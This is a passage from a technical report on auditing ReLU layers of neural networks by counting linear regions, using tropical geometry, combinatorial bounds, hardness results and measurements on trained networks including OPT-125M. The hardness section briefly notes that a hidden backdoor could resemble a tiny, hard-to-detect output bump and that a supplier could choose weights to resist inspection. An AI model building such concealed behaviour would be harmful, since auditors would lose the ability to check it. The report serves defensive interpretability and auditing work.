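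Zhang and colleagues also give an upper limit on how many separate "yes" and "no" areas a classifier can have. Within one region of F, F is affine and G is convex, so F − G is concave, and the points where a concave function exceeds a threshold form a single convex set. So there are at most as many "yes" areas as F has regions and, by the same argument, at most as many "no" areas as G has regions. For f, the limits are four "yes" areas and two "no" areas, but it has only one of each.

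### Checks that use only one half of the expression

The same concavity makes some properties easier to check. Suppose an auditor wants to show that f is never negative. Using the table of regions, the auditor must check seven formulas, each on its own region. With the tropical form f = F − G, it is enough to show that F is at least as large as each of G's two terms, 0 and x + y − 1, everywhere on the plane. F is at least 0 because 0 is one of its terms, and at least x + y − 1 because x + y is one of its terms.

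We can check an upper limit in the same way. To find the largest value of f on the unit square, we subtract G from each of the four terms of F and maximise each difference over the square. Each of these problems is a linear program, because each difference is an affine function minus a convex one. All four maxima are 1 or less, which agrees with the earlier proof from the table.

Finding an upper limit on an MLP layer's push along a chosen direction therefore requires trying the on and off states only of neurons that push forwards and can switch within the set of inputs. The neurons that push backwards can stay inside the linear program. The activation patterns contain the same information, but the tropical form makes this shortcut obvious.

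The shapes also give a worst-case error for a simplified layer. Suppose an auditor changes the bias of the third neuron from −1 to −0.9. One end of its segment moves from (1, 1, −1) to (1, 1, −0.9), a distance of 0.1. Since G(x, y) is the largest dot product between (x, y, 1) and a point of the segment, G can change by at most 0.1 times the length of (x, y, 1), which is at most about 0.17 on the unit square. The largest actual change there is 0.1. The same reasoning applies when an auditor replaces several similar neurons with one, as long as the old and new shapes stay close together. *TropNNC* (Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos, 2026) applies tropical geometry to compressing ReLU networks. Such a compression would be useful in an audit for its error bound, which holds at every input of a given size and doesn't depend on a sample of data.

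### Whether the list of terms is shorter

For f, the tropical form has six terms and the table has seven rows. The saving can grow quickly, because the length of the tropical form is the sum of the lengths of F and G, while the number of conceivable patterns is the product of their maximum lengths. If 40 neurons split evenly by sign, F and G have at most about 2.1 million terms between them, compared with 1.1 trillion conceivable patterns. But if the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied split evenly, F and G could still have about 10^77 terms each.

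No choice of F and G avoids this. Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024) note in *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* that if F has s terms and G has t, their difference has at most s·t linear regions. A function with 10,000 regions therefore needs at least 200 terms in total, twice the square root of the number of regions.

In deeper networks, the list of terms can be much longer than the list of activation patterns. Brandenburg and colleagues calculate how many terms are enough for every network of a given shape under the standard construction. For two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output, the formula gives up to 2^210 terms in G and twice as many in F, while 20 neurons have only about a million activation patterns. The extra terms come from step 2, where every new neuron combines terms from both halves of every earlier neuron. Most of them must be redundant,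 but a program that writes out the expression has to produce them before it can remove them.

A tropical expression is short only if we leave its brackets unexpanded. *On polytopes*, a forum critique of this kind of analysis, uses the example of the simplest possible layer, which applies ReLU to each of d inputs separately. This layer has 2^d regions, so listing them takes exponential time. In tropical notation, the sum of its outputs is (0 ⊕ x₁) ⊙ (0 ⊕ x₂) ⊙ … ⊙ (0 ⊕ x_d), which has only d brackets but expands into 2^d terms. The bracketed version is short because it is the layer's weights written in different symbols.

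F and G are also not unique, since adding the same convex function to both leaves their difference unchanged. This makes it risky to interpret individual terms. Lezeau and colleagues give the example max(0, x, y, x + y) − max(0, x), which equals max(0, y). Neither half contains a redundant term, yet the x terms have no effect on the function, so an auditor who interpreted them would be describing the choice of F and G rather than the layer.

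### What programs have computed

Charisopoulos and Maragos count regions by sampling corners of the zonotope. Their algorithm draws a random upward direction, finds the end of each neuron's segment furthest in that direction, and records the combination of ends. Each combination gives a corner on the upper hull, so the number of different combinations found is a lower bound on the number of regions.

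For a ReLU layer, this is equivalent to running the layer on random inputs and recording the activation patterns, because a direction (g₁, g₂, h) picks out the same corner as the input (g₁/h, g₂/h). The geometry adds a way of choosing inputs that covers the whole space, including some very distant points, and a guarantee about how many draws are enough. If each draw finds any given region with probability at least p, and there are N regions, then ln(N/δ)/p draws find all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For f, the rarest regions turn up in about 5.4% of draws, so roughly 120 draws find all seven with 99% probability.

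In a real layer, an auditor doesn't know p. Sampling will probably miss a region that appears once in a billion draws, and the auditor can't tell from the count that a region is missing. Charisopoulos and Maragos give the algorithm and its proof but no measurements on trained networks.

Lezeau and colleagues' program, TropicalNN.jl, computes regions exactly. It converts a network into F and G, removes terms that never attain the maximum on a full-dimensional set, and pairs the regions of F with those of G. For f there are eight pairs, one of which has an empty intersection. The program can also work through a network layer by layer, which avoids writing out the full expression. It merges neighbouring pieces that share a formula, so it can count fewer regions than there are activation patterns.

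In networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 60 neurons, the program found about 1,800 regions on average and took tens of seconds. Lezeau and colleagues trained classifiers on the MNIST digits with 784 inputs and four to eight neurons per hidden layer. Those with two hidden layers of eight neurons averaged more than 10,000 regions, and the computation took on the order of 1,000 seconds. Networks with one hidden layer had far fewer regions but similar accuracy at the larger widths, so most of the extra regions did little to improve accuracy.

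They also removed redundant terms from the expressions for networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of two to eight neurons. The proportion of terms they could remove was about the same in trained and untrained networks. Training doesn't seem to make the tropical form simpler, at least at this scale.

They use F and G to calculate the size of a box around the origin that is certain to touch every region, which helps with coverage. For f, the smallest such box runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. A search for regions can stay inside the box, although it still has to find them all, and some may touch only the box's edge. Calculating the smallest box also takes a lot of computation, because the exact method searches through combinations of inequalities. Faster estimates can give a box far larger than necessary.

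*TropEx* (Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021) extracts from trained networks only the linear terms that apply to the data, rather than the full list. A summary of Trimmel's talk at AI Sweden describes the result as a tropical function that agrees with the network around every training point but has far fewer regions.

As an example, we apply this kind of extraction to f with two data points, (0.2, 0.3) and (2, 1). The largest term of F is x + y at both points. The largest term of G is 0 at the first point and x + y − 1 at the second. Keeping only these terms gives x + y − max(0, x + y − 1), the capped sum from earlier. It has two regions and matches f only where neither input is negative.

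Unlike a collection of local maps, the extracted function gives a value everywhere, and that value is sometimes right well beyond the data. But the function doesn't show where it is wrong, so an auditor could use it to suggest a description and would need another method to check that description. Trimmel and colleagues used their extracted functions to compare architectures and found that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, differ significantly from fully connected ones in how they use linear regions to generalise.

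### Attention has only an approximate tropical form

The attention layers between a transformer's MLP layers do not fit this algebra exactly. In attention, a token's query vector q gives each available token j a score q·k_j, where k_j is that token's key vector. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its score. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Exponentials are smooth, so attention does not divide its input space into flat-sided regions.

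If we replace attention's weighted average with the value vector of the highest-scoring token, tropical algebra can describe which token is selected. With the keys fixed, the highest score is max over j of q·k_j, a tropical polynomial in q with one term per token, and its regions show which token scores highest for each q. The output is still not a tropical rational function, because it jumps when the highest-scoring token changes, while a tropical rational function F − G is always continuous.

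The difference between real attention and this version depends on the winner's lead. If there are n tokens and the winner leads every other by at least g, the others together receive at most (n − 1)·e^(−g) of the weight. With 1,000 tokens and a lead of 10, this bound is about 4.5%. With a lead of 5, it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. An auditor could use the tropical version, with a known error bound, for heads that concentrate sharply on one token, but not for heads that spread their attention widely.

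Fixing the keys is also a strong assumption. The keys are computed from the tokens' vectors, so if the whole text can vary, each score is a product of two changing quantities, and the borders between regions where different keys score highest are curved. Even if every other token is fixed, a token usually attends to itself, and its score with itself is quadratic in its vector.

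## Bounding the number of regions from the architecture

The three-neuron example f has seven regions, one fewer than its eight conceivable activation patterns. For a single ReLU layer, we can usually calculate the number of regions from the number of neurons, n, and the number of inputs, d, without looking at the weights.

### Adding one neuron at a time

We can count the regions of f by adding its borders one at a time. The line x = 0 cuts the plane into two regions, and the line y = 0 cuts those into four. The third line, x + y = 1, crosses the first two at two points, which divide it into three pieces. Each piece cuts one existing region in two, so the line adds three regions, for a total of seven.

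The same argument works in any number of dimensions. The border of a neuron is a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. Let R(n, d) be the number of regions that n borders make in d dimensions. When we add the last border, the other n − 1 borders cut it into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one region. Therefore:

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

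With no borders there is one region, and a space with zero dimensions is a single point, which nothing can divide. So R(0, d) and R(n, 0) are both 1. The solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from n. It satisfies the recurrence because C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1), the rule that builds Pascal's triangle. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is 2^n and every pattern occurs.

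Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to a 1975 work by Zaslavsky. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a layer reaches this number only if its borders are in general position, which means that no two borders are parallel and no point lies on more borders than there are dimensions, with similar conditions for lines and planes. Otherwise, the formula gives an upper limit. For example, changing the bias of f's third neuron from −1 to 0 makes all three lines pass through the origin, which leaves only six regions. Randomly chosen weights put the borders in general position with probability 1.

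For eight neurons and four inputs, the formula gives 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163. For 16 neurons and four inputs, it gives 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) lists the regions of trained networks using a search that moves from each region to its neighbours. For each neuron, the search solves a linear program to check whether the neuron's border is an edge of the current region. If it is, flipping that neuron in the region's activation pattern gives the pattern of the region on the other side. Every trained network of these two shapes had exactly the number of regions that the formula gives. For 16 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 6,885 and the trained networks averaged 6,884.87, probably because rounding errors hid a region in a few of them. The formula also gives 1,831 for 60 neurons and two inputs, which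 accounts for the roughly 1,800 regions that Lezeau and colleagues found in networks of that shape.

If a trained layer and a random layer have the same shape and are both in general position, they have the same number of regions over the whole input space, so training does not make the full list shorter. Training changes where the regions are and which formulas apply in them. The list can be shorter only on a restricted set of inputs, such as the unit square, where f needs two rows instead of seven.

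### A layer from a real language model

Most current language models don't use ReLU, but Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe a family of models from Meta that all do. The smallest is OPT-125M, which has 12 MLP layers. Hugging Face's *opt-125m / config.json*, the model's configuration file on a site that hosts open models, lists 768 entries in each token's vector and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. So d is 768, n is 3,072, and the formula gives

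C(3072, 0) + C(3072, 1) + … + C(3072, 768) ≈ 2^2486.9

or about 4 × 10^748 regions in one layer. The layer has 2^3072 conceivable patterns, so only about one in 2^585 of them can occur. That is an enormous reduction, and it makes no practical difference.

OPT-125M also normalises each vector before the MLP layer, subtracting the mean of its entries and fixing its overall size. This removes two degrees of freedom, which lowers the maximum number of regions the layer's inputs can reach by a factor of about six.

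The training data could have fallen in only a tiny share of these regions. The OPT corpus has about 180 billion tokens, and training processed 300 billion, with some text repeated. Each token gives the layer one vector. Even if all 300 billion vectors (about 2^38) had landed in different regions, they would have reached about one region in 2^2449.

Text may still be able to reach the other regions. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are more possible 160-token texts than regions. Most of those texts are gibberish, but an attacker may well use gibberish. Counting possible texts therefore can't rule out any regions, and an auditor would need another reason to ignore them.

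One possible reason is that the relevant inputs lie in a space with far fewer dimensions. Serra and colleagues prove that if W1 has a lower rank than the number of inputs, we can stop the sum at the rank. We can also stop it at the dimension of a flat slice, if the auditor only cares about inputs in that slice. With 3,072 neurons, the limits are:

| Dimensions of the slice | Most regions it can meet |
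| --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 4.8 billion |
| 4 | 3.7 trillion |
| 100 | about 2^631 |

A program could list every region in a two-dimensional slice of an OPT-125M layer's input space, such as the plane through three chosen token vectors. This would show exactly how the layer behaves between those vectors, but it would cover almost none of the input space.

Each row of the full list would also be long. Its local map includes a 768 × 768 matrix, which has about 590,000 entries. Gaines and Bi prove that the average region has at most 2d neighbours, which is 1,536 here. The average for this layer is within about one of that limit, so a typical region needs around half of the layer's 3,072 inequalities, and the rest are redundant.

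### How depth multiplies regions

Several ReLU layers in a row can have far more regions than one layer with the same number of neurons. Montúfar and colleagues explain this as folding. If an early layer sends several parts of the input space to the same outputs, one border in the next layer appears in all of those parts, just as a cut through a folded sheet of paper appears in several places when the sheet is unfolded.

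Two neurons are enough to fold a line. With a single input x, let

u = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

As x goes from 0 to 1, u rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes from 1 to 2, u falls back to 0, so both intervals map to the same range of u. If the next layer applies the same fold to 2u, its second neuron switches at u = 0.5, which happens at both x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. That neuron therefore has two borders, and the interval from 0 to 2 has four pieces with alternating slopes. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two neurons give 1,024 pieces between 0 and 2, while a single layer of 20 neurons has at most 21 regions on the whole line.

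With more inputs, Montúfar and colleagues fold each coordinate separately. A layer with n neurons has ⌊n/d⌋ of them available for each of the d coordinates, where the brackets mean rounding down. It can therefore fold ⌊n/d⌋^d boxes onto one. The last hidden layer then cuts that one box into as many regions as it can. For hidden layers with n₁, …, n_L neurons, some choice of weights gives at least this many regions:

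⌊n₁/d⌋^d · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋^d · R(n_L, d)

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a plain stack of ReLU layers with OPT-125M's dimensions, each extra layer would multiply that number by 4^768, or 2^1536. The weights don't have to be exact, because every region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights doesn't remove any of them.

Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* that transformers, though not plain stacks of layers, can approximate piecewise-linear functions whose number of regions also grows exponentially with depth.

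### An upper limit for deep networks

Serra and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of regions by working through the network layer by layer. Within one region of the first layer, the second layer's borders are flat, so the single-layer formula limits how many pieces they can divide it into. This limit is lower where few first-layer neurons are on, because with only k on, the layer's output can vary in at most k directions. If none are on, the output is constant and no later layer can divide the region.

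A network with four inputs and two hidden layers of four neurons has at most 163 regions. All 16 on/off patterns of the first layer can occur, and the second layer can cut the region for each pattern into a limited number of pieces. The pattern with all four neurons on allows up to 16 pieces, the four patterns with three on allow 15 each, the six with two on allow 11 each, the four with one on allow 5 each, and the pattern with none on allows 1. The total is 16 + 60 + 66 + 20 + 1 = 163, whereas multiplying the limits for the two layers would give 256.

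The general bound is the sum of C(n₁, j₁) · … · C(n_L, j_L) over all allowed lists of whole numbers j₁, …, j_L. Each j_i stands for a number of neurons that are off in layer i, and it can be no larger than d, n_i, or n_k − j_k for any earlier layer k.

For a network with four inputs and two hidden layers of eight neurons, the two bounds differ by about a factor of ten. Some choice of weights produces at least 2^4 × 163 = 2,608 regions, by Montúfar and colleagues' formula, and no choice produces more than 163 × 163 = 26,569, by Serra and colleagues' formula. Neither hidden layer is narrow enough to reduce the second product. Gaines and Bi trained networks of this shape, which averaged about 2,245 regions. This average can be below the lower bound because the bound applies to the weights that produce the most regions, not to typical weights.

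For two layers of 16 neurons, the lower and upper bounds on the maximum number of regions are 644,352 and 6,335,289. Serra and colleagues also raised the lower bound for networks whose hidden layers each have at least three times as many neurons as there are inputs, which gives 1,573,125 here. The trained networks averaged 42,243 regions. A single layer of 32 neurons would have 41,449, so depth added very little. *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network* (Montens, 2026) likewise reports that depth barely changed the counts in small trained networks.

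Depth can reduce the maximum number of regions. With four inputs, one layer of eight neurons can have at most 163 regions, the same as the upper bound for two layers of four neurons each. With eight inputs, the single layer's maximum rises to 256, while the bound for the two layers stays at 163. Serra and colleagues prove that one layer always has the higher maximum when there are at least as many inputs as neurons in the whole network. They also show that narrow layers reduce the bound most when they come early, because later layers cannot recover directions that an earlier one has removed.

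To test whether trained networks behave the same way, they counted the exact number of regions in networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits, with 22 neurons split between two hidden layers. They wrote each network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron has a variable that is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and a solver counts the combinations that some image can produce. The counts were lower when the narrow layer came first, which is consistent with the bound. But these networks are very small, since 22 neurons have at most about 4.2 million on-off patterns.

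### How hard counting is in general

Stargalla and colleagues, who catalogued the six definitions of a linear region, prove that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer exactly is #P-hard under all six. A fast algorithm for this would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

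The formula gives the count almost immediately because it assumes the borders are in general position, whereas in the hard cases many borders meet in the same places. For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and three neurons that compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃ before the ReLU. An activation pattern shows which input is larger in each pair, so each region corresponds to one ordering of the inputs. This gives six regions, while the formula gives eight. More generally, we can draw a graph with a point for each input and a line for each neuron, where each neuron computes the difference between the two inputs its line connects. The number of regions is then the number of ways to put an arrow on every line without creating a loop of arrows, and counting those is known to be #P-hard.

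Even deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard under four of the six definitions. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by turning a logic problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "A or B". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B", a first-layer neuron computes ReLU(1 − A − B), which is 1 if both are false and 0 if either is true. Other neurons penalise inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. The single neuron in the second layer switches on only near an input that satisfies every clause. If the problem has no solution, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one region. If it has a solution, the output is nonzero near that solution, so the network has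 more than one region.

These four definitions depend on the function that the network computes. The definition we use for audits depends on activation patterns instead, which makes the question trivial, because a network has more than one region whenever a first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight. The proof still matters for audits under any of these definitions, because it shows that checking whether a network ever outputs anything other than zero can be as hard as solving the puzzle, and a hidden backdoor could look much like that small bump.

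Approximating the count is also hard under those four definitions. For networks with three or more hidden layers and d inputs, no fast method can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2^d of the true count, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. A similar but weaker result holds for two hidden layers. For one hidden layer, it is still an open problem whether a good fast approximation exists.

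Time limits region counting more than memory does. Under three of the definitions, including ours, a program can count regions using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, by testing the conceivable patterns one at a time and keeping only a running count. One OPT-125M layer would require 2^3072 tests.

### What hardness means for a trained layer

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network (if the usual conjectures hold), but they don't show that the regions of any particular trained layer are hard to count. For a single layer with ordinary trained weights, counting is probably easy, because the weights are very likely to be in general position and the formula then gives the answer. The audit is impractical because there are too many regions. The formula also counts regions over the whole space, so it doesn't directly give the number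 that meet a particular set of inputs.

Stargalla and colleagues suggest that regions may be faster to count in trained deep networks, since there is evidence that these networks have fewer regions than their architecture allows. But they also prove that having few regions doesn't guarantee an easy count. Worst cases matter more if the model's supplier had a reason to make it hard to inspect, because the supplier could have chosen the weights for that purpose.

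They also give a fast way to decide whether two networks with one hidden layer compute exactly the same function. We subtract one from the other, which gives another network with one hidden layer, and group the neurons that share a border. If the creases cancel within every group, the difference is affine, and evaluating it at d + 1 suitable points shows whether it is zero everywhere. An auditor can therefore test, without listing any regions, whether a proposed simpler version of an MLP layer is exact, provided it is also built from ReLU neurons. With two or more hidden layers, the same question is as hard as proving that no assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

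### The size at which a full list stops being usable

A full list of regions fails the size test first of the four audit tests. The table shows when this happens for layers with four times as many neurons as inputs, the usual ratio in transformers. The times assume a program that lists a billion regions per second, which is very generous because Gaines and Bi's search solves one linear program per neuron for every region.

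| Inputs | Neurons | Regions | Time to list them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 2,517 | under a hundredth of a millisecond |
| 8 | 32 | 15 million | 0.015 seconds |
| 16 | 64 | 7.1 × 10^14 | 8 days |
| 32 | 128 | 2.2 × 10^30 | 70 trillion years |
| 768 | 3,072 | 4 × 10^748 | about 10^732 years |

A person would struggle to read the 2,517 rows for 16 neurons. For a program, the limit is somewhere between 32 and 64 neurons. At 64, storing the activation patterns without their formulas would take more than five petabytes. The ratio of neurons to inputs also matters, because a wide layer with two or three inputs is still manageable. Gaines and Bi couldn't finish listing the regions of networks with 128 neurons and eight or ten inputs, and stopped their search after eight million regions. A single layer with 128 neurons and eight inputs would have about 1.5 trillion.

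The fourth test, checkability, fails at the same sizes if the auditor has to check a property row by row. But some checks cover many regions at once, such as the proof from the tropical form that f is never negative, and these can work on layers with too many regions to list.

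## Measuring the regions a trained network has and its data visit

The formula gives the number of regions for a single ReLU layer with ordinary weights, but not for a trained network with several layers. It also doesn't give the number of a layer's regions that real inputs reach. To find these numbers, researchers run the network on data, take slices through its input space, or search from one region to the next.

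### Sampling, slicing and searching

The simplest method is to run the network on many inputs, record each activation pattern and count the distinct ones. Patterns can be thousands of bits long, so a program can store a hash of each, a short fingerprint computed from the pattern. As with Charisopoulos and Maragos's sampling, the count is only a lower limit.

Random sampling is most likely to miss small regions. On the unit square, f has two regions of equal size, and a handful of random points will find both. If we change the third neuron's bias from −1 to −1.99, the region where that neuron is on shrinks to a triangle of area 0.00005 at the corner (1, 1). A thousand random points would miss it about 95% of the time. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, cite a result by Balestriero and LeCun that uniform sampling becomes exponentially inefficient at finding small regions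 as the number of input dimensions grows.

A slice avoids this problem by giving an exact count along a line or across a plane. For a line, a program starts with the whole line as one piece and goes through the network layer by layer. Within each piece, a neuron's sum is an affine function of position, so it crosses zero at most once, and the program cuts the piece where it does. For example, the line y = 2 − 3x crosses the borders of f at x = 0, x = 1/2 and x = 2/3, so it passes through four regions. Planes work the same way, with polygons as the pieces. If a neuron's sum is positive at some corners of a polygon and negative at others, its border cuts the polygon in two. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, used both kinds of slice and pointed out that they catch small regions that sampling might miss. But a slice gives no information about anything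 outside it, and the line y = 2 − 3x misses three of the seven regions of f.

In a single layer, an auditor can count the regions along the straight path between two inputs by comparing their activation patterns. The path crosses each neuron's flat border at most once, so the number of crossings equals the number of neurons whose state differs between the two patterns. For example, the inputs (−1, 3) and (2, −0.5) have the patterns 0 1 1 and 1 0 1, which differ in two places, so the path between them passes through three regions. In a deeper network, borders can bend and cross the path more than once, so the number of differing neurons is only a lower bound on the number of crossings.

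The third method, from Gaines and Bi, searches from each region to its neighbours. If the search finishes, it finds every region except any that rounding errors hide. This took up to twelve hours on 32 processors for their largest networks. A search that stops early covers only regions a few steps from its starting point, and these aren't a fair sample of the rest. Qi and colleagues run a similar search inside a box, which keeps the count exact for that box.

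### Typical counts and maximal counts

The bounds in the previous section describe the largest number of regions that any choice of weights can produce. Hanin and Rolnick instead calculated the average number over random weights, such as those a network has before training.

Their argument is easiest to follow with one input. A new region starts wherever a neuron switches, so the number of regions on an interval is at most one plus the total number of switches. Let z(x) be a neuron's weighted sum without its bias. The neuron switches when z(x) passes through a certain threshold, which is minus the bias. If the threshold is random with probability density ρ, the expected number of switches on the interval is

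∫ E[|z′(x)| · ρ(z(x))] dx

Suppose the slope |z′(x)| averages at most C_grad and the density ρ is never above C_bias. Then each neuron adds, on average, at most C_grad · C_bias switches per unit of length. The average number of regions along a line therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of neurons, however they are divided into layers.

The folding network in the previous section gets around this limit because its slopes grow. Each layer doubles them, so a neuron in the tenth layer has a sum that changes 512 times as fast as x. Such a network is also fragile. Hanin and Rolnick took a similar sawtooth network and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, which removed most of the teeth. (Montúfar and colleagues are right that a small enough change leaves every region in place, but the change has to be very small.)

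Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) extends the result to d inputs. For a network with N neurons, where N is at least d, the average number of regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

(T·N)^d / d!

The constant T depends on C_grad and C_bias but not directly on the number of layers. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The weights are random and have a probability density, so they never take special values exactly.
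- The same is true of the biases, even when we already know the weights and the other biases.
- The gradient of every neuron's sum has a bounded average size, and so do its higher powers.
- The density of the biases is bounded, so they don't bunch together at one value.

The network must also not reuse weights, which excludes convolutional networks. Biases often start at zero, which breaks the fourth assumption, but Hanin and Rolnick prove that setting every bias to zero never increases the total number of regions.

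For the whole input space, they argue less formally that the average number of regions is about N^d / d!. The single-layer formula gives roughly the same number when there are many more neurons than inputs, so a deep network with random weights should have about as many regions as one layer with the same number of neurons.

This doesn't lower the count for a single MLP layer, because nearly every choice of weights gives the maximum number of regions. The typical count is lower than the maximum only when an auditor considers several layers together. For a plain stack of twelve ReLU layers with OPT-125M's dimensions, some choice of weights gives at least 2^19383 regions, while N^d / d! is about 2^5391. Both are too many regions for any program to list.

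### Complete counts in trained networks

Gaines and Bi's complete searches let us test this estimate on trained networks. They trained small classifiers to separate three clusters of random points. The table shows their averages for networks with four inputs and 16 neurons per layer, next to the single-layer formula and the number that Montúfar and colleagues' construction can reach.

| Layers | Trained networks | One layer with as many neurons | Reachable with special weights |
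| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | at least 644,352 |
| 3 | about 223,000 | 213,053 | at least 165 million |
| 4 | about 624,000 | 679,121 | at least 42 billion |

The trained networks stay within 10% of the single-layer count, while the number of regions they could reach grows to more than 60,000 times that count. The highest average in the study was 5.03 million regions, for trained networks with five inputs and four layers, compared with 8.3 million for a single layer with 64 neurons. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes that Hanin and Rolnick also found slightly more regions in shallow networks in some of their experiments.

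Gaines and Bi mainly study how the regions fit together. They treat the partition as a graph, with a node for each region and a link between any two regions that share a face. For f, each of the three lines has three pieces, so there are nine links, and a region has 18/7 (about 2.6) neighbours on average. They prove that this average is at most 2d for networks of any depth. In the trained networks, the average approached this limit as the networks grew. For example, with four inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, it was 7.85, against a limit of 8.

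The diameter of the graph is the number of steps between the two regions that are furthest apart. Gaines and Bi prove that it is at most (m + 1)^ℓ for a network with ℓ layers of up to m neurons, however many inputs there are. In one layer of n neurons, a straight path crosses each neuron's border at most once, so any two regions are at most n steps apart. A layer of OPT-125M has about 10^748 regions, but any two are at most 3,072 steps apart. These short paths don't make it easier to visit every region, because the number of possible paths is enormous.

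The diameters they measured are rough estimates. Each is the midpoint between an upper and a lower estimate, and for one layer of 16 neurons they report about 22.5, although the true value can't exceed 16. The estimates still support the claim about inputs, because networks with the same layers had nearly the same estimated diameter with two inputs as with five.

Gaines and Bi also examined where data points fall among the regions of three more realistic networks. One classified MNIST digits from five learned features, and the search found all its regions. Another predicted California house prices, and the third classified the small photographs of CIFAR10. For these two, the search stopped at eight million regions, roughly one in 190,000 of the housing network's total. Gaines and Bi then drew 10,000 training points for each network and added any regions containing these points that the search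 had missed.

In all three networks, the regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, which is above the average for all regions. This may be partly because large regions are more likely to contain a data point and also tend to have more faces. Size can't be the whole explanation, because in the MNIST network the difference grew during training. Gaines and Bi leave the cause open. For an auditor, the higher neighbour count means that regions containing real inputs take more inequalities to describe than a typical region does.

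In both classifiers, regions with data were also more likely than others to extend to infinity, so their local maps can apply to inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. The housing network showed the opposite pattern, with data tending to lie in bounded regions.

### How much training changes the count

Hanin and Rolnick's theorem covers trained networks only if the constants C_grad and C_bias stay small, and nothing guarantees that they will. They therefore counted regions during training. In networks that classify MNIST digits from 784 pixels, the number of regions along a line through the origin and a training image started very close to the number of neurons, N. It dipped early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value. The number of regions on a plane started near N²/2 and changed in the same way.

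The average distance from an input to the nearest border also changed little. It stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, so local maps hold over shorter distances in larger networks. Within one network, the distances for individual inputs varied over many orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor guide to how far the local map holds around any particular input.

Digit recognition is an easy task, so Hanin and Rolnick also tried tasks where many regions should help. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in the plane. The estimate for these networks is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The count rose as the networks memorised more points, but only by a small factor. The exception was the largest set of points, where training failed.

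Qi and colleagues studied that exception more closely. They used the same three layers of 32 neurons and random labels, and counted every region inside the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, finding about 1,150 before training.

| Points to memorise | Regions after 50,000 passes through the data |
| --- | --- |
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
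| 10,000 | 41 |

With up to 2,000 points, the region count rose by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.7. With 10,000 points, it fell to a small fraction of its starting value, and the network formed no effective boundary between the two labels. A low region count can therefore mean that a network has learned very little, so an auditor can't treat it as evidence of an orderly solution. The networks were tiny and trained on pure noise, where even a larger dataset has no pattern to learn, so these results don't show that harder real tasks reduce the number of regions.

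Qi and colleagues also trained three-layer networks with one input to copy functions with a known number of linear pieces. In theory, a function with 16 pieces needs at least five neurons. The smallest network that learned such a function to within their error limit had 144 neurons. None of the networks they tried, which had up to 192 neurons, learned a function with 24 or 32 pieces to within that limit. So weights that produce many regions seem hard to find by training, even when the task requires them.

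The training objective matters too. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared networks trained on labelled images with networks trained by self-supervision, which learns from unlabelled images, for example by matching two altered copies of the same picture. They used the program SplineCam to compute the exact linear regions on a plane through three images from different classes. Within each dataset, all the networks had the same main architecture.

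On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions in the slice and an accuracy of 88%, while SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 84%. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the classifier had 78,178 regions and an accuracy of 80%, while SimCLR had 8,080 regions and an accuracy of 76%. MoCo, another self-supervised method, was also less accurate on MNIST than one of the supervised methods, but it had more regions.

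A tenfold difference between networks of the same shape is larger than Hanin and Rolnick's results might suggest. But Muthivhi and van Zyl counted regions in a small area near the data, whereas Hanin and Rolnick's plane counts for MNIST covered an infinite plane. Training can move regions into or out of a small area without changing the total much.

### Regions move away from the training data

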